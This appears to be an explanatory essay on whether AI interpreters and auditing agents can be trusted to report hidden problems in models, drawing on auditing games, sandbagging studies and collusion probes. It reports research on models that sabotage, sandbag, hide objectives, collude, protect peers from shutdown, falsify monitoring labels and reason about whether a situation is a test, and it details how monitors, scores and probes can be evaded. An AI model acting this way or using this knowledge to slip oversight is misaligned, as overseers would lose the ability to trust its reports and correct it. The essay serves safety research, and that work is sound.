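The interpreter with the false warm start rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The normal interpreter also did badly on plausibility, and its statements became less plausible as its score rose.

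False statements can get such a high score in at least two ways. Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly even when told to lie, and that word carries much of the information the reconstructor needs. An interpreter that started from only the final paragraph of Claude's normal summaries reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a regular way, so that the reconstructor could learn which falsehoods went with which activations.

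In another test, Zhang and Turner added a sentence to every warm-start summary stating that Carthage must be destroyed. The main training removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. Because the sentence was always the same, it took up space without helping to rebuild anything. This kind of training therefore removes useless statements fairly quickly, but it can keep false statements that are useful.

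The 99.3% figure should not be applied to Anthropic's own interpreters, because the experiment used one small, dated model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard setup, and nobody would choose a false warm start in practice. The interpreter for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate than either interpreter in the experiment but had a lower FVE (0.61). Comparing FVE between interpreters is therefore a bad way to tell which is more accurate.

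The increase in unsupported details that Lek and colleagues found during training also suggests that a high score does not show that an explanation is true. On three open models, the FVE had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with an index of unsupported claims and bad writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat rate of false claims, so the rise may depend on the model or the training setup. When Lek and colleagues based the reward on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell, for example from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B, but most claims still lacked support.

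In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in a released interpreter's descriptions with a false alternative and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Only about 2% of the changes made a detectable difference, though the true share is probably higher because the test wasn't very sensitive. Paraphrasing the descriptions left the score largely intact, but masking their content words made it collapse, so the score seems to depend on the gist.

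Dingeto built a small artificial setting in which the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, which were false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained reconstructor relied much less on that wording but still relied on the true claims. Such codes can develop without intent, because training rewards any wording that helps reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their interpreters when they paraphrased the descriptions. Testing those interpreters with a separately trained reconstructor would be a useful further check.

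The score is even weaker against an interpreter that is trying to deceive. Dingeto had an adversary edit false descriptions to raise their score while keeping the lies, and the edits removed about 87% of the penalty for lying. Probes on the activations could detect the lies, but only after Dingeto had trained the subject model to keep the relevant content easy to read. With that training, the probes had an AUC (the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one) of 0.95. Without it, the AUC was 0.51, close to guessing. Developers would also have to choose the content in advance, and the largest model Dingeto trained this way had only 160 million parameters.

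### Scoring by predictions on unseen tasks

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps predict what the subject model will do, rather than whether it matches the activations. Someone who believed the label "banking" would expect switching off the feature to change the model's answers about mortgages. If it changes only answers about cyberattacks, the prediction is wrong, even if the label had a high score.

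A 2025 case study, *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, proposes to score whole interpretability methods in this way. One AI agent develops a method using practice tasks. A separate agent then uses the method on tasks that the first agent never saw. The score depends on how much the method improves the second agent's performance and how much computation the method saves. One task is to predict which of several training examples would most improve the subject model. Researchers can train the model on each example and measure the result, so nobody has to decide whether an explanation sounds convincing.

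The author insists on mechanical checks and rules out AI judges as optimisation targets. If developers optimised a method to satisfy an AI judge, the method would exploit the judge's biases instead of explaining the subject model. If the judge is an untrusted model, it might also favour the subject model on purpose.

This rule has a drawback for detecting scheming. People would like a method that finds the situations in which a subject model behaves badly, but some judge has to recognise the bad behaviour, and often only an AI model can do so at the necessary scale. The author therefore doubts that developers could optimise directly for finding these situations.

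Long-term scheming may also escape the tests, because the methods would learn from inputs of limited length. If a model's goal played out over a period ten times longer than any of those inputs, a method could predict everything in the tests without representing that goal. The author is more hopeful about telling deliberate underperformance from random failure, because the tests already include estimating how well a model can perform with the best prompt. Even so, an untrusted interpreter could predict ordinary behaviour well and fail only on the few tasks that involve a hidden goal.

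In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested existing tools on the same principle. They collected odd behaviours from real conversations and measured how edits to the prompt changed them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

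A predictor model then read a transcript and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Some predictors could also use a tool that reads activations: a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools led to better predictions than the transcript alone. This held for predictors from three companies.

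The tools supplied information that helped the predictor in some cases and misled it in others. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but they rarely connected the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

This result weakens the idea that a readable description amounts to an explanation, but the tools can still be useful. A transcript often contains good clues to a model's ordinary behaviour but may contain none to something the model conceals, and the same kinds of tools have helped in audits of models with planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the predictors from running experiments on the subject model, because that would have been close to looking up the answers.

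### Should people trust simple tools or testable claims?

Interpretability researchers disagree about what to rely on when a score can't show whether an explanation is true. Some argue that trust in a tool should fall as its complexity rises. A natural language autoencoder is as hard to understand as the model it describes, and it can write things that aren't in the activation. A simple probe gives far less information but can't invent an explanation. People trust some very complex systems, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, because researchers have compared their predictions with known answers. The most serious questions about AI models have no known answers to use for comparison, so on this view complexity is a reasonable warning sign.

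Others reply that whether a claim can be tested doesn't depend on how complex the tool that produced it is. One researcher used simple methods on a tiny language model and wrongly concluded that it had learned the grammar of quotation marks and brackets. A few test sentences showed that the model was attending to the most recent bracket and didn't track how deeply the brackets were nested. Complex tools can also produce testable claims, such as the descriptions of the Russian replies.

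The reply is right wherever a good test exists, but its author concedes that there may not be one for sandbagging or scheming. Other claims can be tested only partly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't observe whether a subject model believes it is being tested, but when they made test prompts more realistic, their interpreter tended to report such suspicions less often. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same result would appear if the model were merely registering that a prompt looked artificial. The experiment supports the claim that something in the model tracks how realistic a prompt is, but doesn't show whether the model suspects a test.

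Neither side of this exchange mentions that simplicity is an advantage when the interpreter is untrusted. A linear probe has no goals, so it can be wrong but can't deliberately withhold a finding. This matters most when an interpreter reports that it found nothing. People can test a report of a particular problem whatever tool it came from, but a report of nothing gives them no specific claim to follow up, so they must rely on what they know about the interpreter.

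## What do audits of models with known secrets show about AI auditors?

Researchers can learn how far to rely on an interpreter by giving it a model whose secret they already know. In an auditing game, one team trains a secret into a subject model, such as a hidden goal or a habit that the model denies having. A second team examines the model without knowing the secret and submits a report, which the first team can grade because it knows the answer. The auditors can be people, AI agents, or both.

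### A model trained to want high scores

Several later games build on Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgement and scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers made up 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began to exploit mistakes it hadn't been trained to exploit. The behaviours that exploit these mistakes have nothing in common except the high scores they supposedly earn, so the researchers concluded that Haiku had acquired a general objective of getting high scores. They also trained it never to reveal this objective.

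Four teams investigated the model, and three had access to its training data. After an open-ended period, each team was told one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with training data succeeded and the fourth failed. The successful teams had found a very small set of documents about reward-model mistakes, so they could read the full list or ask the model for it.

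Interpretability helped, though less than it first seemed to. The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It found the documents by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the features that became active. An ordinary search of the training data for texts similar to that sentence worked equally well, so the team's success is not strong evidence that the features revealed knowledge the model was hiding.

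The features did better on the harder question of why the model had put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the data for similar text found only recipes, but the features active at that moment included some about reward-model mistakes. Switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. Anthropic still advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, partly because a real model's training data may not contain a few documents that explain everything.

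### AI agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the same game to an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

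A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had specified, and 88% of its runs produced a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each subject model and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess gave 56 subject models. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each subject model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten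 final guesses was right.

| Tool the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that has the subject continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that has the subject write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that starts the subject's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing the subject's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

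The three best tools don't look inside the subject model. Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with the easiest subjects, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. These tools raised the average success rate on those subjects from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on subjects with the stronger training. The hardest subjects had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training. Across all tools, the agent identified their secrets only 22.2% of the time.

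Agents also failed to use good evidence. One subject model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming-contest problems, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may close some of this gap. For now, an honest agent may see the evidence and still leave the problem out of its report.

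AuditBench also provides little evidence about how much to trust an audit that finds nothing. Every subject model had a secret and the agent was told to find it, so the agent never had to decide whether a secret existed. The benchmark therefore can't measure a false-alarm rate.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work without taking care to hide it. For comparison, they included two harmless versions without this training. A person working with an auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's overall reports and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, its summaries of single conversations usually described the sabotage correctly, but it lost these findings when it combined about 2,100 transcripts into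 an overall assessment.

Here the auditor's report omitted a finding that was in its log, with no sign of intent, though such an omission would normally suggest deliberate concealment. It happened because the harmless models also behaved oddly, often enough that the sabotage didn't stand out in the averages. An omission like this is a good reason to read the log but isn't proof of collusion.

The best AI models did somewhat better than the human auditors in the sabotage tests by Shenoy and colleagues, so adding people to an audit doesn't always help.

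### Do activation oracles help?

Activation oracles, the interpreters that answer questions about activations, typically start as copies of the subject's base model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for instance, uses one to ask whether a subject believes it is being evaluated or in real use. The researchers ask the question twice, swapping the order of the two options, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last.

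Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* presents these oracles as able to uncover secrets that researchers have trained into a model. One model had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle could recover the word from the model's activations. In AuditBench, the auditing agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle's help, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone.

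Other tests were less favourable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently made up details when the researchers pressed for them. Some apparent successes came from reconstructing the text near the activation, which a reader could have looked up. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, made four changes to the training that made the oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable.

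An auditor can partly compensate by checking the oracle's most confident answers first. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), every oracle tested gave correct answers about a secret word higher confidence than incorrect ones at least 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Checking in this order saves some work, but a false answer can still rank near the top.

Karvonen and colleagues found that activation tools, including oracles, didn't improve predictions of ordinary behaviour in their tests. The predictor could query the oracle up to five times per case. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions and settings for each tool, but this made no difference. Barez and colleagues conclude from this work that oracles don't yet give interpretability agents clear gains.

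Planted secrets may be easier to read than natural behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internals in a fairly interpretable way. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also finds that the training method strongly affects how readable a planted behaviour is. An agent's success in an auditing game could therefore overstate how well it would detect a goal that developed gradually during ordinary training.

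An oracle can also learn to miss a particular secret. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an ordinary oracle recovered the hidden word from a Taboo model's activations. Oracles trained further on that model's activations could fail to report the word, even though the activations still contained the information. This is a serious problem for developers who adapt an interpreter to its subject to make it more accurate, because the interpreter may also learn not to report what the subject conceals. The failure requires no intent. Because the blind spot concerns one concept, an auditing game with a different secret could miss it.

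### Detecting a model that holds back

The interpreter may also have a secret, because it could be sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could detect sandbagging in models that answer benchmark questions. The work came from the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI, with one researcher from Anthropic.

One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse than they could on some tests, and three were harmless. A password restored the sandbagging models' full performance, which confirmed that they had the ability. A team of three or four auditors then had 160 working hours to identify the sandbagging models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission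 to train the models, it got two right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Missed sandbagging, and harmless models looked suspicious |
| Prompting the models to do better | Unreliable |
| Probes for deception | Gave correct warnings about one sandbagging model on many tests, but also false alarms |
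| Training on one correct answer to the same kind of question | Restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but sometimes improved harmless ones too |
| Training on other kinds of question, or training against refusals | Ineffective |

Restoring a sandbagging model's performance was thus easier than identifying which model was sandbagging. Developers could train an interpreter on correct explanations whether or not they think it is holding back, but they would need correct explanations for the kind of finding it might conceal. Training on other kinds of question didn't work, so an interpreter trained to label harmless features well might still give vague labels to the ones that matter.

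These results come from a single team of auditors, and both sandbagging models in the main game started from Llama 3.3 70B. Taylor and colleagues caution that underperformance trained into a model may be easier to remove than underperformance that serves the model's own goals. They also tested only questions with clear answers, and sandbagging may be harder to detect in open-ended work such as interpretability.

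### Finding a secret and reporting it

An auditing game tests whether an agent can find a secret when it has no particular reason to hide what it finds. In AuditBench, the agent was told to name a planted behaviour in a Llama model, and nothing suggested that its answer would have consequences for that model. Its success rate therefore estimates d from the earlier calculation, the chance that a willing interpreter finds the problem. It provides almost no evidence about c, the chance that the interpreter conceals what it finds.

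A model that can label something correctly may still not do so. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of frontier models from several developers, and one of the behaviours was falsifying labels meant for AI monitoring. A reader of the post on auditing agents asked whether an AI auditing itself or its successor would report what it found, and suggested having models with planted behaviours audit their own copies. That would test the most concerning pairing, though a copy might fail because it shares the original's blind spots.

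Developers could also mix subject models with known problems into an interpreter's real work, using the same instructions and stated consequences for every model and not telling the interpreter which ones were planted. Barez and colleagues recommend testing automated interpreters on cases with known explanations. They also suggest similarly blinding the human experts who check explanations, so that they don't know which explanations came from a random sample and which an automated check flagged.

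Suppose an interpreter reports the problem in all 60 of 60 planted cases. If its true miss rate were 5%, it would have only a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all 60, so people can be 95% confident that its miss rate is at most about 5%. A single miss in 60 would raise that limit to 7.7%, and lowering it to 1% would take 299 cases without a miss. These limits assume that the cases are independent, which 60 variations on one problem would not be.

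In the earlier example, where 10% of subject models hide something and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a miss rate of 5% would leave a 0.6% chance that a model with a clean report is hiding something. This estimate accounts for deliberate concealment by the interpreter as well as honest misses, but only if the interpreter treats planted and real cases alike.

A capable interpreter may be able to tell planted secrets from real ones. An employee pressed one of the saboteurs trained by Treutlein and colleagues to release a model without permission. The saboteur's reasoning included the question "Is this real or a test?" and the idea that, if this was a test, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for later sabotage. An interpreter could reason the same way about planted secrets. It would have better evidence because it reads the subject's internals, and the traces that make planted secrets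 easy to find may also show that they were planted.

Even partial recognition weakens the result a great deal. Suppose the interpreter recognises a share q of the planted cases and always reports those honestly. It treats all other cases as real and misses a share m of the problems in them. Its miss rate on planted cases is then (1 − q)m. Sixty successes show that this rate is at most about 5%, so m could be as high as 5% / (1 − q). If the interpreter recognises 90% of the planted cases, it could miss half of the real problems, and the risk after a clean report would then be 5.5% instead of 0.6%. If it recognises 95% or more, the 60 successes put no limit on m.

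Developers could make planted cases harder to recognise by using problems that arose naturally in earlier models, such as the Russian replies to English prompts, provided the interpreter hasn't read about them. They could also check whether planted cases are too easy to recognise by training a separate model to tell them from real ones. Failure by that model would be some reassurance, but a more capable interpreter might still notice a difference it had missed.

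## Is a weaker but more trusted interpreter good enough?

If a capable interpreter can recognise planted problems, even a perfect test score is weak evidence that it would report real ones. Developers could instead use a trusted model, which is usually too weak to conceal things well. It would find fewer problems, but people would have less reason to suspect it of leaving some out on purpose.

### What people gain and lose

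A weak interpreter that misses a finding and a strong one that hides it may write the same vague label. But people can learn the weak interpreter's limits by testing it on features they already understand, since it is unlikely to recognise the test and try harder. It is harder to test whether a strong interpreter would hide findings, because it is more likely to recognise the test.

A weak interpreter is also less likely to work out what depends on its report. Even if it tried to hide something, it would probably do so clumsily, for instance by leaving a contradictory result in its log.

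A model's weakness is a reason to trust it not to scheme, but it rules out few other problems. A weak model can still be lenient toward its peers, because leniency doesn't take much planning. In the replication of the shutdown experiments, the smaller Qwen3.5 models tended to protect their peers more than the larger ones did. A weak interpreter's errors may also correlate with the subject model's. Small judges' mistakes were only weakly correlated with those of frontier judges, which is encouraging, but a small interpreter that learned from the subject model's own outputs could share its false beliefs.

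### When is the strong interpreter worth the risk?

Suppose a trusted interpreter finds and reports 50% of hidden problems. A strong one would find 90% if it were willing to report them, but it conceals with probability c when there is something to hide. It therefore reports a share of 0.9(1 − c), and the two interpreters are equally good when

0.9(1 − c) = 0.5, so c ≈ 0.44.

The strong interpreter reports more problems than the trusted one only if it conceals less than about 44% of those it finds. Even if it concealed 40% of them, it would still report 54% of all problems, slightly more than the trusted one.

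In general, the limit is 1 minus the trusted interpreter's detection rate divided by the strong one's. It changes a lot with the skill of the trusted interpreter:

| Problems the trusted interpreter reports | Limit on c for a strong interpreter that can find 90% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 78% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 22% |
| 80% | 11% |

A detection rate of 50% is plausible for a smaller model in an auditing game. In AuditBench, a small model's success rate ranged from 22% to 58%, depending on its tools. Problems that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones. If subject models become more capable while trusted models stay the same, the trusted interpreter's detection rate will probably fall, and developers will be under more pressure to accept a strong interpreter they can't vouch for.

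Counting all problems equally can also make the strong interpreter look better than it is. Suppose one hidden problem in ten is severe, and the strong interpreter conceals all the severe ones but none of the others. Then c is only 10%, and the strong interpreter reports 81% of all problems. But it reports none of the severe ones, while the trusted interpreter reports half of them if it finds severe problems as often as others. People deciding on a release should therefore compare the two interpreters on the most severe problems.

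Developers can use both interpreters. If they follow up any problem that either one reports, the result depends on how much the interpreters' abilities overlap. In the table, "full overlap" means that the trusted interpreter finds only problems that the strong one could also find.

| Chance of concealment (c) | Strong interpreter alone | Both, with full overlap | Both, with independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
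| 0 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 20% | 72% | 82% | 86% |
| 60% | 36% | 66% | 68% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Adding the trusted interpreter helps most when the strong one often conceals problems, and it guarantees a detection rate of at least 50%. This guarantee holds only if the trusted interpreter writes its report without influence from the strong one. Using both also raises more false alarms. If each interpreter independently flags 5% of harmless subject models by mistake, together they flag almost 10%.

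### Why c is hard to estimate

If a strong interpreter reported five planted problems out of five, people could be fairly confident that it reports more than half of such problems, because one that reported only half would report all five about 3% of the time. But the result applies to real problems only if the interpreter reports them as reliably as planted ones. Establishing that is a bigger obstacle than running enough tests.

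Evidence from related behaviour doesn't narrow the range of c much. The UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage when models worked on other models, which suggests a c near zero. But some models in the shutdown scenarios protected a peer up to 99% of the time, which suggests a c far above 44%.

There may be no single value of c. An interpreter could report a harmless quirk but conceal a dangerous goal, or become more likely to conceal problems when its instructions mention retraining. Developers would need to estimate c again for each kind of problem and each new version of the interpreter. A trusted interpreter's detection rate is easier to estimate, which is an advantage even when the rate is low.

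### How much does an interpreter's size matter?

OpenAI found in 2023 that more capable models wrote better labels for neurons. Paulo and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models also wrote better labels, but the gain seemed to level off. Labels from a Claude model and from Llama 70B, a much more accessible open model, got very similar scores.

Larger models also gave higher scores on average to the same labels, because they were better at using a label to predict what a feature would do. A weaker trusted model that checks a strong model's labels may therefore reject some good ones.

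In 2026, Meng and colleagues trained interpreters specifically to describe features, and larger interpreters did better up to the largest size tested, 27 billion parameters. These were all smaller than Llama 70B, so the finding is compatible with the 2024 result. Quality might rise quickly among small models and slowly among large ones, in which case a medium-sized trusted model could label features almost as well as a frontier model. But each 2026 interpreter described a network of its own size, so this doesn't show how well a small interpreter would describe a large subject model. The 2024 result is also old, and labelling features from examples is easier than planning experiments.

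Specialised training might produce an interpreter that is skilled at one job and too limited to scheme. One researcher tried this by training a network to translate the internal weights of tiny language-model-style networks into program code. The translated program did the same thing as the original in 73% of cases. The test was favourable because the tiny networks had been compiled from programs, which made them far tidier than networks that learn from data. The translator was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it translated. At that ratio, an interpreter for a frontier model would be unaffordable, and it would no longer be a weak model.

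### Linear probes as the extreme case

A linear probe is the weakest possible interpreter. It multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can't have a motive, but it can detect only what it was built to detect.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* introduces NARCBench, a benchmark that tests how well probes detect collusion between agents. The benchmark's main part has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents discusses two options and votes. In the collusion runs, the researchers secretly told two of the agents to push for the worse option. They then trained a probe on the agents' activations to find the direction that best separated colluders from honest agents. An agent's score is how far its activations point in that direction.

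The researchers compared five ways of judging the whole group. One, called Deception Split, ranks the four scores from highest (s₁) to lowest (s₄) and calculates

D = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − (s₃ + s₄)/2.

A high D means that two agents differ clearly from the other two. This method ranked collusion runs above honest ones with an average AUC of 0.893 for Qwen3-32B on new kinds of scenario, such as code review and a card game with hidden signals.

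When the researchers told all the agents that they were being evaluated, the agents still colluded, and the AUC of Deception Split fell to 0.819. Three of the other methods fell by 0.03 to 0.07, and one rose from 0.552 to 0.660. These losses are fairly small, but AUC measures only how well a method ranks the runs, and developers also have to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, a probe with a fixed threshold caught 87% of collusion attempts, 71% when the researchers warned the agents about the monitor, and 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

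Deception Split needs honest agents for comparison, which a single interpreter doesn't have. Developers could compare several copies of an interpreter, but if all of them concealed the same finding, their scores would be similar and D would be close to zero.

### Does probing the interpreter end the regress?

If people need a second model to watch the interpreter, they may need a third to watch the second. Developers could stop this regress by using a probe to check the interpreter's activations for signs of concealment. They wouldn't have to worry about the probe colluding, but they would have to show that it detects concealment rather than something correlated with it.

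Detecting collusion from a model's activations is difficult. The best probe in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* had an AUC of 1.00 for telling colluders from agents that had refused the same instruction. The AUC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text and measured the activations again, because the probe had mostly been detecting the instruction. A second probe, trained on agents that were free to join or refuse, kept an AUC of 0.73 in the same test. Even the best version of this second probe caught only 45% of collusion attempts with false alarms in 1% of honest cases.

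To imitate an interpreter that conceals something without being instructed to, the researchers trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights. Both kinds of probe ranked these agents well above harmless ones. At the thresholds chosen earlier, though, the first probe flagged every group with such agents but also 21% to 28% of the harmless groups. The second flagged no harmless groups but caught only 14% of the groups with the trained goal.

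Collusion was harder to detect when nobody had asked or trained the agents to collude. In a test where agents approved each other's work without enough information to check it, three of the five NARCBench methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.73. The NARCBench paper cautions that these agents may have shown poor judgement instead of colluding, in which case there was less for a probe to detect.

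Deception probes can also react to honest text that merely discusses deception, so an honest interpreter could set off a false alarm by describing a deceptive subject model. The risk may be higher for an interpreter that translates activations into prose, because developers insert the subject model's activation directly into it. A probe on the interpreter might then respond to deception in that activation even if the interpreter is honest.

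An imperfect probe could still change the choice between a strong and a trusted interpreter. Suppose it catches 45% of concealments and people treat each alarm as a reported problem. The strong interpreter's effective probability of concealment falls to 0.55c, and the limit on c rises from 44% to 81%. If the probe catches only 14%, the limit rises to 52%. These detection rates come from agents in committees, so they are only a rough guide to how often a probe might catch an interpreter concealing something.

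False alarms matter more when an interpreter labels many features. If ten labels in a million are dishonest, a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate and 45% detection would flag about 10,000 honest labels and four or five of the dishonest ones. It would be more practical to probe the interpreter while it writes a few important reports.

Probing therefore moves the regress to an easier question. People have to judge whether the concealment they staged is similar enough to real concealment, rather than whether another model can be trusted. They could instead probe the subject model directly, but then they would need to know in advance which problems to look for. A probe on the interpreter has to detect only concealment, whatever the interpreter finds.

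### Can a small model hold its ground?

A trusted interpreter is less useful as a check if it defers whenever a stronger model disagrees. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters handled disagreement. The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a remark was sarcastic, and explained their choices. When two models disagreed, one of them, the judge, saw the other's answer and explanation, then answered again. The researchers measured influence on a scale from 0, where the judge never moved towards the other model's answer, to 1, where it always switched.

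Most scores for pairs of the larger models were above 0.5, so judges were often swayed. But size did not reliably predict which model would sway the other. The small Gemma and Llama models influenced the larger models in their families at least as much as the larger models influenced them, while small Qwen models had little effect on large Qwen models.

High confidence didn't protect a judge from persuasion either. Gemma 27B gave the same answer in all ten repetitions for about 98% of the sarcasm questions, yet its average influence score as a judge was 0.89. Influence varied more with the judge than with the model trying to persuade it. Developers therefore can't use size or confidence to choose a checker that resists persuasion, and would have to test it with the interpreter it will check.

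Whether Qwen 72B could see its own first answer also mattered. When it could, Llama 70B seldom persuaded it (an influence score of 0.13) and often pushed it further towards that answer. When the researchers removed the first answer, the score rose to 0.76 and this backlash almost disappeared. The same change barely affected Llama. A trusted interpreter should therefore write down its conclusion before it sees the strong interpreter's, and people should keep both its first and its revised conclusion.

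Forbidding all discussion between the two interpreters would be wasteful. Laustsen and colleagues found that pairs of different models were more accurate than pairs of the same model, and that small judges gained more from large peers than large judges gained from small ones. An honest strong interpreter's explanation can correct the trusted one's mistakes, but a dishonest one can use a good explanation to talk it out of a correct finding. The cases where the trusted interpreter changed its answer are therefore worth a person's attention.

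The study covered a single exchange on simple questions, with compressed versions of the models. None of the models was trying to mislead another, so a scheming interpreter might be more persuasive than these results suggest.

### Combining strong and weak interpreters

Developers can use a strong interpreter to propose explanations and a weaker, trusted one to check them, because checking a specific claim is usually easier than discovering it. For example, if the proposed explanation is that a feature responds to mentions of cyberattacks, the trusted interpreter can test this on new texts.

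A report that finds no problems gives the trusted interpreter less to check than one that names a specific problem. Developers could make omissions easier to catch by requiring the strong interpreter to describe every feature in a chosen group and predict when each will fire. Vague descriptions would then lead to poor predictions, provided that someone else chooses the test texts. The strong interpreter shouldn't choose the group either, because this check wouldn't help if the important feature weren't in the group.

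The trusted interpreter could also go first and flag anything odd for the strong one to investigate. The strong interpreter then couldn't omit a flagged finding, but it might still explain it away, so a person should see both the flag and the explanation.

An interpreter from another developer may have less reason to protect the subject model, but its errors may be just as correlated with those of the original interpreter. Using one therefore protects better against an interpreter favoring models from its own developer than against mistakes that both interpreters make.

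An older model has a longer record of use, and it may have no information about the subject model. It can label features from texts or run experiments with little preparation, but it would have to learn what a new model's activations mean before it could translate them. Training on those activations could help it do so, but could also train it to miss a particular secret, as happened with some activation oracles. Developers would then need to test the interpreter again, because its earlier record would no longer be a reliable guide.

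Human spot checks work better when people can choose what to read. In the earlier example of a million labels with one made vague on purpose, a random sample of 50,000 had a 5% chance of including it. If a trusted interpreter labels the same features, people can spend those 50,000 readings on cases where the two disagree. Assume that the trusted interpreter has a 50% chance of giving the dangerous feature a more revealing label:

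| Share of labels on which the interpreters disagree | Share of disagreements people can read | Chance that people see the vague label beside a more revealing one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |

If the interpreters disagree on half of the labels, people who check the disagreements are no more likely to see the vague label than if they checked a random sample, although the more revealing label beside it would make the problem easier to notice. That much disagreement is realistic, since even the largest interpreter trained by Meng and colleagues disagreed with the reference label about half the time. People could check only the disagreements where the trusted interpreter's label mentions something dangerous, such as deception. That would make the reading manageable, but people would find only the dangers that the trusted interpreter can recognise.

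## What do AI developers do today when a model helps to examine a model?

Anthropic's published accounts show that it mostly relies on capable models from the subject model's own family rather than weaker models it has more reason to trust. These models mostly examine behaviour by running test conversations, scoring the answers and summarising logs. Interpreters that read activations play a smaller part. In both kinds of work, people may never learn of a problem if the examining model doesn't report it.

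OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published an equivalent account of the risk of using their models in this way. Most of the public evidence about current practice comes from one company, though the other two may use their models this way just as much.

### A model that worked on its own tests

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems, because they were short of time. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the tools that measure its capabilities.

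Anthropic thought the risk was small for two reasons. It considers its standard training unlikely to produce a model with coherent, dangerous goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. One critic calls this circular, because the model helped to run the process that cleared it. The objection makes the lack of evidence less reassuring, although outside testers ran some of the evaluations. It applies less to the argument about training, which doesn't depend on the software that Opus 4.6 debugged. But that argument is a prediction about what training usually produces, and people test models because such predictions can be wrong.

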